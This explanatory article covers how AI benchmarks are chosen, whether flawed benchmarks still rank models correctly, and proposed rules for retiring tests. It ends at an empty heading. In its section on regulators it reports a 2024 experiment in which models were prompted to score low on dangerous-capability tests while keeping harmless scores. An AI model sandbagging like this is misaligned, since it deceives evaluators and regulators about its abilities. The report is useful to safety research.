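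A company's own test can still be good. Developers can afford expert question writers, and they often know before anyone else what their models can't do. OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified became one of the most popular benchmarks of 2025. Rivals reported it too, which they would have had little reason to do if it had clearly favoured OpenAI's models. Readers don't have that reassurance when only a test's maker reports it.

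### Paper authors and benchmark makers

Academic authors have less freedom to choose. In their review of about 100 critical studies, Eriksson and colleagues describe pressure on researchers to report results on the dominant benchmarks, even when a more specialised test would suit the work better. Researchers often publish a benchmark together with a new model. If the model becomes popular, later authors use the same benchmark to compare their work with it, so a benchmark can become dominant almost by accident. The evidence for this pressure is case histories and researchers' accounts, and the review doesn't report how often peer reviewers ask for the standard baseline.

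Cost also gives authors a reason to use an established test. Suppose an author wants to compare a new model with ten older ones, and running one model on a test costs $500. On an established test, the author can run the new model for $500 and copy the ten published scores. On a new test, the author has to run all eleven for $5,500, if the older models are still available. The review of machine-translation papers showed that authors do copy scores in this way.

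Benchmark makers have little reason to keep a test up to date. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had made safety benchmarks. Only one regularly updated his, and he gave each dataset he published an estimated expiration date. The other four had made no updates since publication and planned none, mostly because updating would take too much time and money or because they had no incentive. One had intended to keep improving his benchmark but gave up because he never found out whether anyone was using it.

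The interviews covered only five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts, so they can't show how common these attitudes are. The interviewers asked mainly about changes in what counts as safe, but participants brought up saturation and leaked questions themselves. Li and colleagues add that the field has no agreed rules for when makers should revise or retire a benchmark.

Esposito and Zhang argue that makers will spend too little on quality because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose that spending x thousand dollars on improving a test is worth a total of 20√x thousand dollars to the people who rely on it. The benefit minus the cost is greatest when the maker spends $100,000. A maker who pays the full cost but receives only half the benefit would do best to spend $25,000, a quarter of the ideal amount.

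This result depends on makers receiving only part of the benefit. That is a reasonable assumption for a free public test, but Esposito and Zhang don't measure the share makers receive and leave that to future research. Their data cover pay for more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. The pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This supports their claim that difficult test questions are expensive to produce, but doesn't show that makers spend too little on them.

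Citations may give makers another reason to leave an old benchmark unchanged. Papers that use a saturated benchmark still cite it, and its maker gets no comparable reward for withdrawing it. A harder successor brings new citations, so makers also have more reason to replace a benchmark than to repair it. This is conjecture, because the makers interviewed talked about time, money and feedback, not citations.

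### Journalists, buyers, investors and regulators

There is little direct evidence that readers prefer a familiar test. Baack and colleagues cite research which found that industry sources tend to lead news coverage of AI and that journalists often take companies' claims at face value. They also cite a study of three newspapers, which found that reporters treated AI's impact as inevitable but its direction as disputed. Neither finding is about benchmarks, so the idea that journalists favour tests they already know is conjecture. The evidence on investors is also weak, consisting mainly of The Markup's remark that companies want to impress them.

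Professional users may gain less from seeing well-known benchmarks reported than companies assume. In earlier interviews cited by Li and colleagues, people who work with AI generally knew the limitations of benchmarks and often considered them insufficient for making decisions. Industry participants in Li and colleagues' own study relied on internal evaluations, which drew on user logs, user feedback and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. A buyer without the staff to run such evaluations has more reason to rely on scores from well-known benchmarks.

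The EU's AI Act doesn't require regulators to use MMLU or any other old benchmark by name. Eriksson and colleagues list the parts of the Act that deal with benchmarks (Articles 15, 51, 58, 66 and 68, and Annex XIII), and none of them names a specific one. Article 51, on general-purpose models with systemic risk, refers only to "appropriate" technical tools and methods, including benchmarks. This open wording may let companies propose tests that suit them.

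A company facing regulation may prefer a low score if a high one would bring stricter rules. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their scores on tests of harmless ones. The experiment shows that a developer could lower a model's scores selectively, but it isn't evidence that any developer has done so to avoid regulation.

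### Can a worse test survive because nobody wants to switch alone?

An old test might persist even if every developer would prefer a better one. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote to The Markup in 2024 that once a benchmark is widely used, it is hard to switch away from it because people want to compare new models with earlier ones.

A simple game shows how this could work. Two developers, A and B, each choose between an old test and a better new one. The first number in each cell is A's gain, and the second is B's.

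| | B reports the old test | B reports the new test |
|---|---|---|
| A reports the old test | 3, 3 | 2, 0 |
| A reports the new test | 0, 2 | 4, 4 |

If both developers report the old test, one that switches alone falls from 3 to 0, so neither wants to switch. If both report the new test, one that goes back alone falls from 4 to 2, so neither wants to go back. Both would be better off with the new test, but they can remain stuck with the old one.

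The old test is also the safer choice. If A thinks B will report the new test with probability p, reporting the new test is worth 4p to A on average, and reporting the old one is worth 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p. The new test is the better choice only if p is above 60%.

Real developers, however, can report both tests. Suppose A and B each get 3 points if they both report the old test and 4 if they both report the new one, and that reporting a second test subtracts 0.5. If both start with the old test and A adds the new one, A gets 2.5 instead of 3. B can then report only the new test and get 4, because A also reports it. A then drops the old test and gets 4 as well. A loses half a point for one round, whereas it would have lost three by switching outright. A developer that thinks only about its next release still wouldn't add the new test first, but one that plans a few releases ahead would.

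Companies report many tests at once in the release reports that *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* draws on, including those for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Developers can also run a rival's model on a new test, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in autumn 2026. This means a developer that moves first can still publish a comparison, so the payoff of 0 in the game is probably too low.

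The 2025 announcements don't suggest strong lock-in either. If developers were stuck with the same old tests, their lists of benchmarks should largely match, but nearly two-thirds of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements, and the most popular one, AIME 2025, was new that year. Self-promotion explains this pattern better, although developers with different products would also choose different tests.

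Still, 74.5% of the announcements included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The desire for comparable results may have helped keep these tests in use. But two announcements could each include one of the five without having a test in common.

The game fits academic research better. Researchers have limited space in a paper and often a small budget, and they can't be sure that reviewers will accept an unfamiliar test. BLEU's long dominance in machine translation looks much more like the game's stable bad outcome than anything in the companies' announcements does.

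### Good reasons to keep an old test

A developer may also have good reasons to stay with an old test, since a new one may have faults that nobody has found yet. FutureHouse reported errors in Humanity's Last Exam about six months after its release, and a developer that adopted it at once could not have known about them. Critics have had years to find the faults in MMLU, so readers know roughly how far to trust it.

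Newer tests can also be slow and expensive to run. Eriksson and colleagues cite research finding that some evaluations take weeks or months, a long time when companies release new models so often. OpenAI reportedly spent large sums on computing to get the best possible result on ARC-AGI. An ordinary run would cost less, but a multiple-choice test with short answers is cheaper still.

Epoch AI's choices suggest that these practical reasons matter even to an evaluator with no model to sell. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it prioritises benchmarks that are widely used, not yet saturated and related to economically valuable tasks, and it runs only those that are easy to run. The study lists five that Epoch AI ran itself, including GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and the hardest problems from MATH. All three come from benchmarks that were among the companies' fifteen favourites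 in 2025.

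## Can a flawed benchmark still rank models correctly?

A benchmark with errors in its answer key and little room for scores to rise may still put models in the right order, and that may be all someone needs to choose between them. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), makes this case in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he is a director.

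Hardt accepts the usual complaints about benchmarks, including gaming, narrow goals and poor transfer to the real world. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview, introduces him as someone who thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. He wants to explain why they have worked anyway. Statisticians recommend keeping test data locked away, because developers who reuse it can end up fitting their models to it. Machine-learning researchers put their test data online and competed on the same items for years, yet the field made real progress. Hardt argues that a model's score rarely carries over from one dataset to another, but its rank often does. He therefore considers rankings, not scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks.

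### The evidence from image recognition

The best evidence that a flawed benchmark can still rank models correctly comes from ImageNet, which researchers competed on throughout the 2010s. If they had merely fitted their models to its test images, the ranking should have changed substantially on new images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested this by collecting a new test set. In one version of that set, none of the thirteen best models moved by more than one place, and several of the swaps were between models whose original scores were too close to tell apart.

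Accuracy held up much less well. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) report in *ImageNot* that it typically fell by 11% to 14% on the new test set. They also wanted a harder test, because the new images came from the same website as the old ones, showed the same kinds of object, and were also labeled by human annotators.

The ImageNot dataset matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 images in each, but differs in almost everything else. Its categories don't overlap with ImageNet's. A program picked images from the web because their captions resembled the definition of a category, and no human checked the labels, so many are wrong. The images in the two datasets look so different that a model trained to identify which one an image came from was right 97% of the time.

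Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine well-known model designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. They gave every design the same budget for adjusting its training settings and fixed the rules in advance, so that they couldn't keep adjusting until the expected order appeared. The nine designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

Scores ranged from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. But the best design scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on both datasets (0.60/0.40 and 0.85/0.57). Across all nine designs, the relative improvements on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99. Researchers who had spent the decade competing on ImageNot would probably have picked the same winners.

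This is strong evidence for those nine designs, but they may be an unusually favourable sample. Salaudeen and Hardt chose them partly because they were available in public model libraries, and a design is more likely to be included in a library if it has already worked on other data. They also mention earlier research in which rankings did not carry over cleanly to some smaller, older image datasets.

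### Which errors leave the order intact

A dataset full of wrong labels can still rank models correctly. Suppose models A, B and C would get 90%, 80% and 70% on a four-option test with a perfect answer key. Someone then replaces a fifth of the official answers with options picked at random. Any model matches a random answer a quarter of the time, so each score becomes 0.8 × accuracy + 5 points, which preserves their order.

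| Model | Perfect key | A fifth of the key random | B shares the key's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| B | 80% | 69% | 84% |
| C | 70% | 61% | 61% |

In the third column, the order is the same but the gaps shrink from 10 points to 8. Smaller gaps take more items to detect. If the two scores are treated as independent, separating A from B at the usual 95% level takes at least 96 items with the perfect key and about 235 with the faulty one. An evaluator can therefore make up for random errors by adding items. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a proof that, when annotators are unreliable, collecting only one label per item is best for ranking. With that approach, 3,000 labels cover 3,000 items, rather than 1,000 items with three labels each.

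The last column shows an error that more items won't fix. B learned the subject from the same faulty source as the people who wrote the key, so it repeats all of their mistakes and overtakes A. Any fault that helps or hurts particular models can change the ranking. The entry rule for Humanity's Last Exam may be an example. It admitted only questions that certain leading models got wrong, which put those models at a disadvantage against equally good models that weren't used in the selection.

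Real answer keys contain both kinds of error. When Alibaba's researchers corrected Humanity's Last Exam, some models' scores rose more than others', but the ranking stayed the same. On ImageNet, label errors began to matter as models improved. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' accuracy on the original labels with their accuracy on a new, more careful set. For the weaker half of the models, the two rose together almost in a straight line, but the relationship was weaker among the best models. Several models agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. Hardt's defence is therefore weakest for the leading models, where companies compete hardest and score differences are most likely to be due to chance.

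### Unequal preparation among language models

The argument is even weaker for language models. Salaudeen and Hardt trained every design on the same images, whereas each language-model developer chooses its own training data and usually keeps it secret. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most models have no public figures on how much of the test data they were trained on, and outsiders can't measure it without access to the training data.

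A developer can also gain an advantage without using any test items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied the effects of preparing a model for the kind of task in a benchmark, for example by adding multiple-choice questions to its training data. They consider this legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it leaves some models better prepared than others.

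They tested 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K and compared those trained before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to describe such preparation in their reports. Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the training computing power, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The main quantity, θ, is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same computing power. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

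The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ shrank to a small, statistically insignificant value.

Models trained with more computing power still scored higher after the extra training, so it did not erase the real differences between models. The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. They gave the extra training to copies of the older models, which produced a gap between the copies and the originals like the one between old and new models. Training both groups then removed the gap.

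Evaluators normally score HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, by checking which complete answer the model gives the highest probability, without showing it the options. Newer models had no significant advantage on either test in this form, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, with lettered options. Their advantage on MMLU disappeared when the researchers ran it without lettered options. The newer models' lead on MMLU therefore seems to come mostly from being better at multiple-choice questions, not from knowing more or having memorised the test.

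The correction moved models by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one model moved by 21. These are large changes for someone choosing between two models. However, shuffling 56 models at random would move them by about 19 places on average, so the uncorrected rankings still contained a lot of information.

### What equal preparation achieves

If unequal preparation distorts rankings, removing it should make benchmarks agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, checked this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks by training each model on each benchmark's own training questions before testing it. This raised the average share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order from about 76% to about 88%. (The study reports this as a rise in Kendall's τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs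 in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.) Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

The increase is convincing because the models and benchmarks were the same both times. The final level of agreement is less impressive, because the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and almost any test will rank the largest above the smallest. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks because of problems during the extra training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. The method may work less well on benchmarks like these.

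It also needs suitable training questions, which many benchmarks lack. AIME, for example, has no official training set. The choice of substitute matters a great deal. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

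Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one solved example, which the model first practises on to learn the format. The model then practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the official answers, and gets a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often. To check whether practising on the test questions gave models an unfair advantage, Wang and Heckel also had models practise on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The results on the two halves were nearly the same.

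Researchers used the method to check claims that further training improves reasoning. In published scores, specialised versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, beat the original by an average of 27 points. The gap almost disappeared after every version was given this practice training. Some of the 27 points may reflect differences in how the various papers ran their tests. Models trained on the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead, so the method doesn't erase every advantage.

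Equal preparation might also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper, treats a leaderboard as a game between developers. It proves that current benchmarks have no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing its strategy. If the evaluator tunes every model before testing, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

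Even with these corrections, the ordinary ranking can still be right for some purposes. Hardt compares a model that is better prepared for a benchmark to a weaker student who has studied harder for the exam. A company that plans to train a model further on its own data should prefer the stronger model, even if it was less prepared. Someone who will use the model without further training may be better off with the better-prepared one, provided the benchmark resembles the work.

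The corrections also require retraining the model, which outsiders can't do with most closed models unless the developer offers it as a service. All three experimental studies used open-weight models, so they don't show how much unequal preparation affects a comparison between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### Combining tests can upset the order

Evaluators often combine many tests into one ranking, hoping that the faults of individual tests will cancel out. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show that this creates a new problem. They treat each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from election theory, then implies that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. One condition is that adding a third model should not change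 the order of the first two.

Suppose model A beats model B on three tests and loses to it on two, and the evaluator ranks models by total wins. A leads by three to two. Now a weaker model, C, joins. It loses to both on the first three tests, and it beats A but loses to B on the other two. A gains three wins against C, for a total of six, while B gains five, for a total of seven. B now leads, although neither A's nor B's answers have changed.

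Averaging the scores avoids this problem, but random errors that don't change the ranking on one test can still reverse the combined ranking. Suppose A gets 90% in mathematics and 70% in law, while B gets 75% and 80%. A leads on average by 80% to 77.5%. If half of the answers in the mathematics key become random, the mathematics scores fall to 57.5% and 50%. A still leads in mathematics, but by half as much, so B now leads overall by 65% to 63.75%.

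Zhang and Hardt examined eighteen benchmarks that combine several tests, and found that the more the tests disagreed, the more the overall ranking could shift in response to irrelevant changes. For example, adding weaker models to HELM, Stanford's collection of tests, changed the order of the leading ones. These results come from the worst changes the researchers could find, so ordinary changes would usually affect the ranking less. A combined ranking is most stable when all its tests agree, but in that case there is little reason to combine them.

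### What easy tests are still good for

An easy test can also be useful to people who never publish the result. Hardt's example is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. Developers tested new designs on it because doing so took little computing power, then scaled up the promising ones to ImageNet. Later research found that the two datasets largely agree on the ranking of popular models.

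A saturated test can still show that a model has got worse. Suppose a model scores 97% on a 1,000-item test, then 90% after its developer compresses it to run faster. The drop is more than six times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real. A steady score would be less informative, because the compression could have damaged abilities that the test is too easy to measure.

Small models also need easier tests. Zhang and colleagues left out most of the benchmarks that require written answers, partly because they were too hard for models the size of GPT-2. If every model scores near zero, the test separates them as poorly as one on which they all score near 100%.

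The most detailed evidence concerns how developers choose training text. They can't afford to train a large model on every possible collection, so they train small models and hope that the best collection for those will also be the best for a large one. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined which of 30 benchmarks suit this purpose. They used models trained on 25 collections and checked, for every pair of collections, whether the small models came out in the same order as the large ones. They call the share of matching pairs "decision accuracy".

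They also calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each benchmark. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models, and the noise is how much one model's score fluctuates between saved versions near the end of its training. Both are divided by the average score. The ratio predicted decision accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise did on its own.

The table shows how well models with 150 million parameters predicted the order of models with 1 billion. The ratios are for the larger models.

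| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, was an excellent guide. GSM8K, which is too easy for the leading models, was slightly worse than a coin toss because the small models used to plan them can hardly solve any of its problems.

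The last column scores the same items in bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, adjusted for the answer's length. This score can distinguish two models that both fail a problem if one assigns the correct solution a higher probability. It improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks, so changing the scoring can sometimes make an unsuitable test useful.

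Removing parts of a test can help too. Heineman and colleagues found that the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than all 57 together. They suspected that answer-key errors made some subjects noisy. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the overlap is only weak evidence for their suspicion.

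### What the models are being ranked on

A correct ranking doesn't show which ability a benchmark measures. Decision accuracy, for example, only compares a benchmark's ranking of small models with its ranking of their larger versions. If the small models that are better at guessing what question writers want have larger versions that are also better at it, a science benchmark will have high decision accuracy whether or not it measures ability in science.

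Agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that their rankings are correct either. When models had equal preparation, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in Zhang and colleagues' scores. That factor may be general ability, or mostly the amount of computing power used in training. Model size may likewise explain why knowledge and reasoning tests rank models much alike. Ranking models by size alone would work fairly well, even though a parameter count doesn't test reasoning.

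The same doubt applies to ImageNet's rankings. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that they are largely consistent across several ways of scoring, although about a fifth of the images have more than one plausible label. The official competition let a model make five guesses per image and counted the answer as correct if any guess matched the label. For a photograph of a dog sitting in a street, a model could guess three breeds of dog, a mailbox and a street sign, all plausible, and still be marked wrong. Stable rankings show that some designs are consistently better at this task, but not that the task defines object recognition well.

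Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result from comparing models to measuring what a model can do, which many users need to know. If three models would get 60%, 55% and 50% on a perfect test of medical diagnosis, a flawed test might rank them correctly, but a hospital that saw only the ranking would not learn that even the best model is wrong in four cases out of ten.

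## What should decide whether a benchmark is kept, repaired or retired?

Habit mostly determines whether a benchmark stays in use or disappears, because nobody has the job of withdrawing it. The two main alternatives researchers have proposed are checklists of faults, which require human judgment, and formulas that use models' scores to calculate whether a test still separates the models. The formulas are faster and more consistent, but most can't be used to check whether the answer key is right, and none can show that the questions measure the intended ability.

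### Checklists and life cycles

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, list seven reasons to stop using a benchmark:

- saturation
- contamination
- statistical bias, as when a fraud test has so few frauds that a model scores well by calling everything honest
- a high rate of errors in the answer key
- an obsolete task, such as unscrambling letters in a test meant for reasoning models
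- assumptions that no longer hold, as when a test asks a model to find one fact in a long text but real users need it to combine several
- semantic drift, meaning that words or labels have changed their meaning since the makers wrote the test

San Joaquin and colleagues set no thresholds and compare their criteria to case law, in which precedents build up over time. This makes the criteria flexible, but it also lets a company with a good score on an old test argue that the test isn't saturated yet.

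Their distinction between repair and retirement is more useful. Makers can often fix contamination or statistical bias by removing leaked items or rebalancing the data. An obsolete task or a false assumption usually means retiring the whole test. If the answer key contains errors, the decision depends on how many there are. In each case, a public report should give the reasons, the date of the change, any alternatives and advice on how to read old results. If the makers no longer maintain the benchmark, a government agency or industry panel could issue the report, with a right of appeal.

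Their sample report, which is partly fictional, retires the faulty tasks in the original SWE-bench from November 2025 and recommends SWE-bench Verified instead. Within months, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) then estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Anyone who retires a test therefore needs to audit its replacement as carefully as the original.

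Reuel and colleagues place retirement at the end of a five-stage life cycle, after design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. They say a benchmark may be retired because it is saturated, its task no longer matters, or a better alternative exists. Its makers should then announce the decision, archive the data and code, and mark the benchmark as retired wherever its results appear. But none of the 46 criteria in their scoring system covers retirement, because they couldn't assess it for benchmarks still in use.

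Akhtar and colleagues advise makers to write rules for revising, expanding or retiring a benchmark while designing it. One advantage of writing them this early is that nobody yet knows which companies they will favour.

### Formulas based on scores

Akhtar and colleagues also want evaluators to monitor the gap between the leading models instead of the record score. They treat the first- and fifth-ranked models as indistinguishable if the gap between them is no more than 1.96 standard errors. Leaderboards would publish confidence intervals and the spread of the top scores, so readers could see when a test was close to no longer separating the top models. Benchmark makers could then add harder items or refresh the test before retiring it.

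Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, propose a discriminability score that covers all the models tested, not only the leaders:

DS = (σ / mean score) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the models' scores. Qian and colleagues consider a result above 0.4 good and one below 0.2 minimal. They tested 11 models on 15 benchmarks. The result was 0.74 for AIME 2024, 0.16 for MATH-500, and 0.11 for the science test ARC.

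These results depend heavily on the choice of models. All 11 were open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and scored between 0% and 53% on AIME 2024. The high DS is good evidence that AIME separates models of that kind. But Vals AI had archived AIME as saturated because the leading models all scored near the top.

Dividing by the mean also favours hard tests. If two tests both have a standard deviation of 10 points, but the mean score is 20% on one and 80% on the other, the first part of the formula gives 0.5 for the harder test and 0.125 for the easier one, a fourfold difference for the same spread.

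Qian and colleagues use a separate measure for suspicious items, which counts inversions, cases where a smaller model answers an item correctly and a larger model from the same family doesn't. The score is exp(−12 × inversion rate), so a test with no inversions gets 1. MMLU-Pro got 0.36, which implies inversions in roughly 8.5% of comparisons, while AIME 2024 got 0.85, or about 1.4%. An inversion can be a sign of a wrong answer key, because the larger model may have been right and the smaller one may have matched the error by luck. But lucky guesses on sound items also produce inversions, and such guesses are much more common on multiple-choice tests like MMLU-Pro than on AIME.

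A wrong key causes no inversion if every model gives the same correct answer. A better way to find such errors is to look for items on which strong models agree with one another but not with the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and found 63 wrong keys among 69 disputed questions. Checking 69 questions by hand takes far less work than checking thousands. The method will still miss errors that models share with the key, including any they have memorised.

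Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, avoids a single retirement date by letting old tests fade. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, combines 452 benchmarks into ratings for different kinds of work and gives each benchmark a weight:

weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Hudson multiplies a benchmark's discrimination, coverage and recency to get its weight. Discrimination is the spread of scores among the ten best models released in the past 12 months. Coverage is the share of recent models with a score on the test, and recency is higher when the newest models have scores on it. Each factor is scaled so that the best benchmark gets 1. A test with 0.9 for discrimination, 0.2 for coverage and 0.3 for recency gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054, so it barely counts. Hudson recalculates the weights for each period, so MMLU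 can count in a ranking for 2022 even if it no longer counts in one for 2026.

Including coverage in the decision makes popularity a factor again. Hudson defends coverage as a measure of confidence, not validity, and a score based on three models is weak evidence. But a good new benchmark starts with low coverage, and a specialised one may never get much.

The discrimination factor also does not adjust for the number of items. Suppose ten equally good models would each get half of all possible questions right. On a 30-item test, chance alone would produce a gap of about 28 points between the highest and lowest scores, compared with about 7 points on a 500-item test. The smaller test would get the higher weight because it is noisier. Subtracting the spread expected from chance would largely fix this.

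All of these formulas also depend on how the evaluator ran the test. OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the test. A retirement rule has to specify the set-up, because the test looks ready to retire at 99.9% but worth keeping at 62.7%.

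### FrontierMath Tier 4 and METR's tasks

Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, to its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025. The best model scored about 5%, and Epoch AI suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated in September 2026.

henry's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes what happened in between. OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected. Epoch AI then had two AI models flag doubtful problems and asked mathematicians to review them. The revised Tier 4, published in June 2026, corrected 12 problems and dropped 7, leaving 43.

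The benchmark was declared saturated when GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. This rule counts successes by any model on any attempt, so a test could be declared saturated while every individual model was still unreliable. That made little difference in this case, because Astra itself scored 97.6%, about one problem short of perfect.

Tier 4 could still distinguish between some strong models by the usual statistical standards. Claude Fable 5 had scored 90.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0%. If the results are treated as independent, Astra's lead was about 1.5 standard errors over Fable 5 and 2.4 over Sol. The stronger reason for moving on was that a better model could solve only one more problem than Astra had.

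Changes to the problems in June had already made comparison with older results harder. At launch, all the models together had solved only three of the original 50 problems. Even if all three stayed in the test and all 12 corrections turned failures into successes, the score would be 15 out of 43, or 35%. The rise to 97.6% is far too large for the revision to explain, but the revision could easily account for smaller differences between old and new scores.

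Epoch AI already had harder tests. One of them, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, asks models to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A program checks the proofs, so there is no answer key to get wrong, although someone could still mistranslate a conjecture into the program's language. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. This leaves plenty of room for higher scores, but the test can't yet rank those four.

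METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025. METR also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Tasks that people can finish quickly had become too easy to measure the strongest models.

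Because METR's scale is based on how long tasks take people, it can compare results from different sets of tasks, which a percentage can't do. An increase from 1 hour to 27 over 20 months is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, whereas METR reports one about every 3.6 months. Progress may have sped up, or the change of tasks may have affected the result. Two tasks that each take a person ten hours can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so measuring tasks in human time doesn't guarantee that results from different sets are comparable.

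### Linking an old scale to a new one

A more direct way to connect the old and new tests is to run some models on both. In the item response model that Desai and colleagues used, the chance that an AI model answers an item correctly depends on the AI model's ability minus the item's difficulty. If the items within each test are about equally hard, this difference is the log-odds of the score, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers.

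Suppose models A, B and C take both tests, and D is an old model that is no longer available:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 31% |
| B | 90% | 50% |
| C | 95% | 68% |
| D | 60% | about 14% (estimated) |

B's log-odds are 2.2 on the old test and 0 on the new one. The difference is also about 2.2 for A and C, so the new test is 2.2 units harder. D's log-odds on the old test are 0.4. Subtracting 2.2 gives −1.8, which corresponds to a score of about 14% on the new test.

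Real models won't agree as perfectly as the three in this example. A model that memorised the old test will do worse than expected on the new one, and including it in the calculation will make the new test look too hard. Running more models on both tests makes the link more reliable and such cases easier to spot.

Shared items can also link the old and new scales when no model has taken both tests. If the makers carry 100 sound, secret items over to the new test, they can estimate each item's difficulty from the old models' answers and again from the new models' answers. The average difference between the two estimates shows how far to shift the new scale. The 31 problems that apparently did not change in the FrontierMath revision could serve this purpose if Epoch AI kept the results for each problem.

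Evaluators need to link the old test to the new one before the old one saturates. On a 200-item test, going from 99% to 99.5% means answering one more item correctly, but it shifts the log-odds as much as going from 50% to 67%, so a link based on such scores would be very unstable. Tier 4 and the Erdős problems have almost no useful overlap, because only Astra has scored above zero on the Erdős problems. A link between them would depend on about one failure and two successes.

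A single scale also hides differences between subjects. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that in the index's September version, Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. If an evaluator used models like these to link an old mathematics test to a new programming test, the result would depend on which model they chose.

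### One imagined benchmark under each rule

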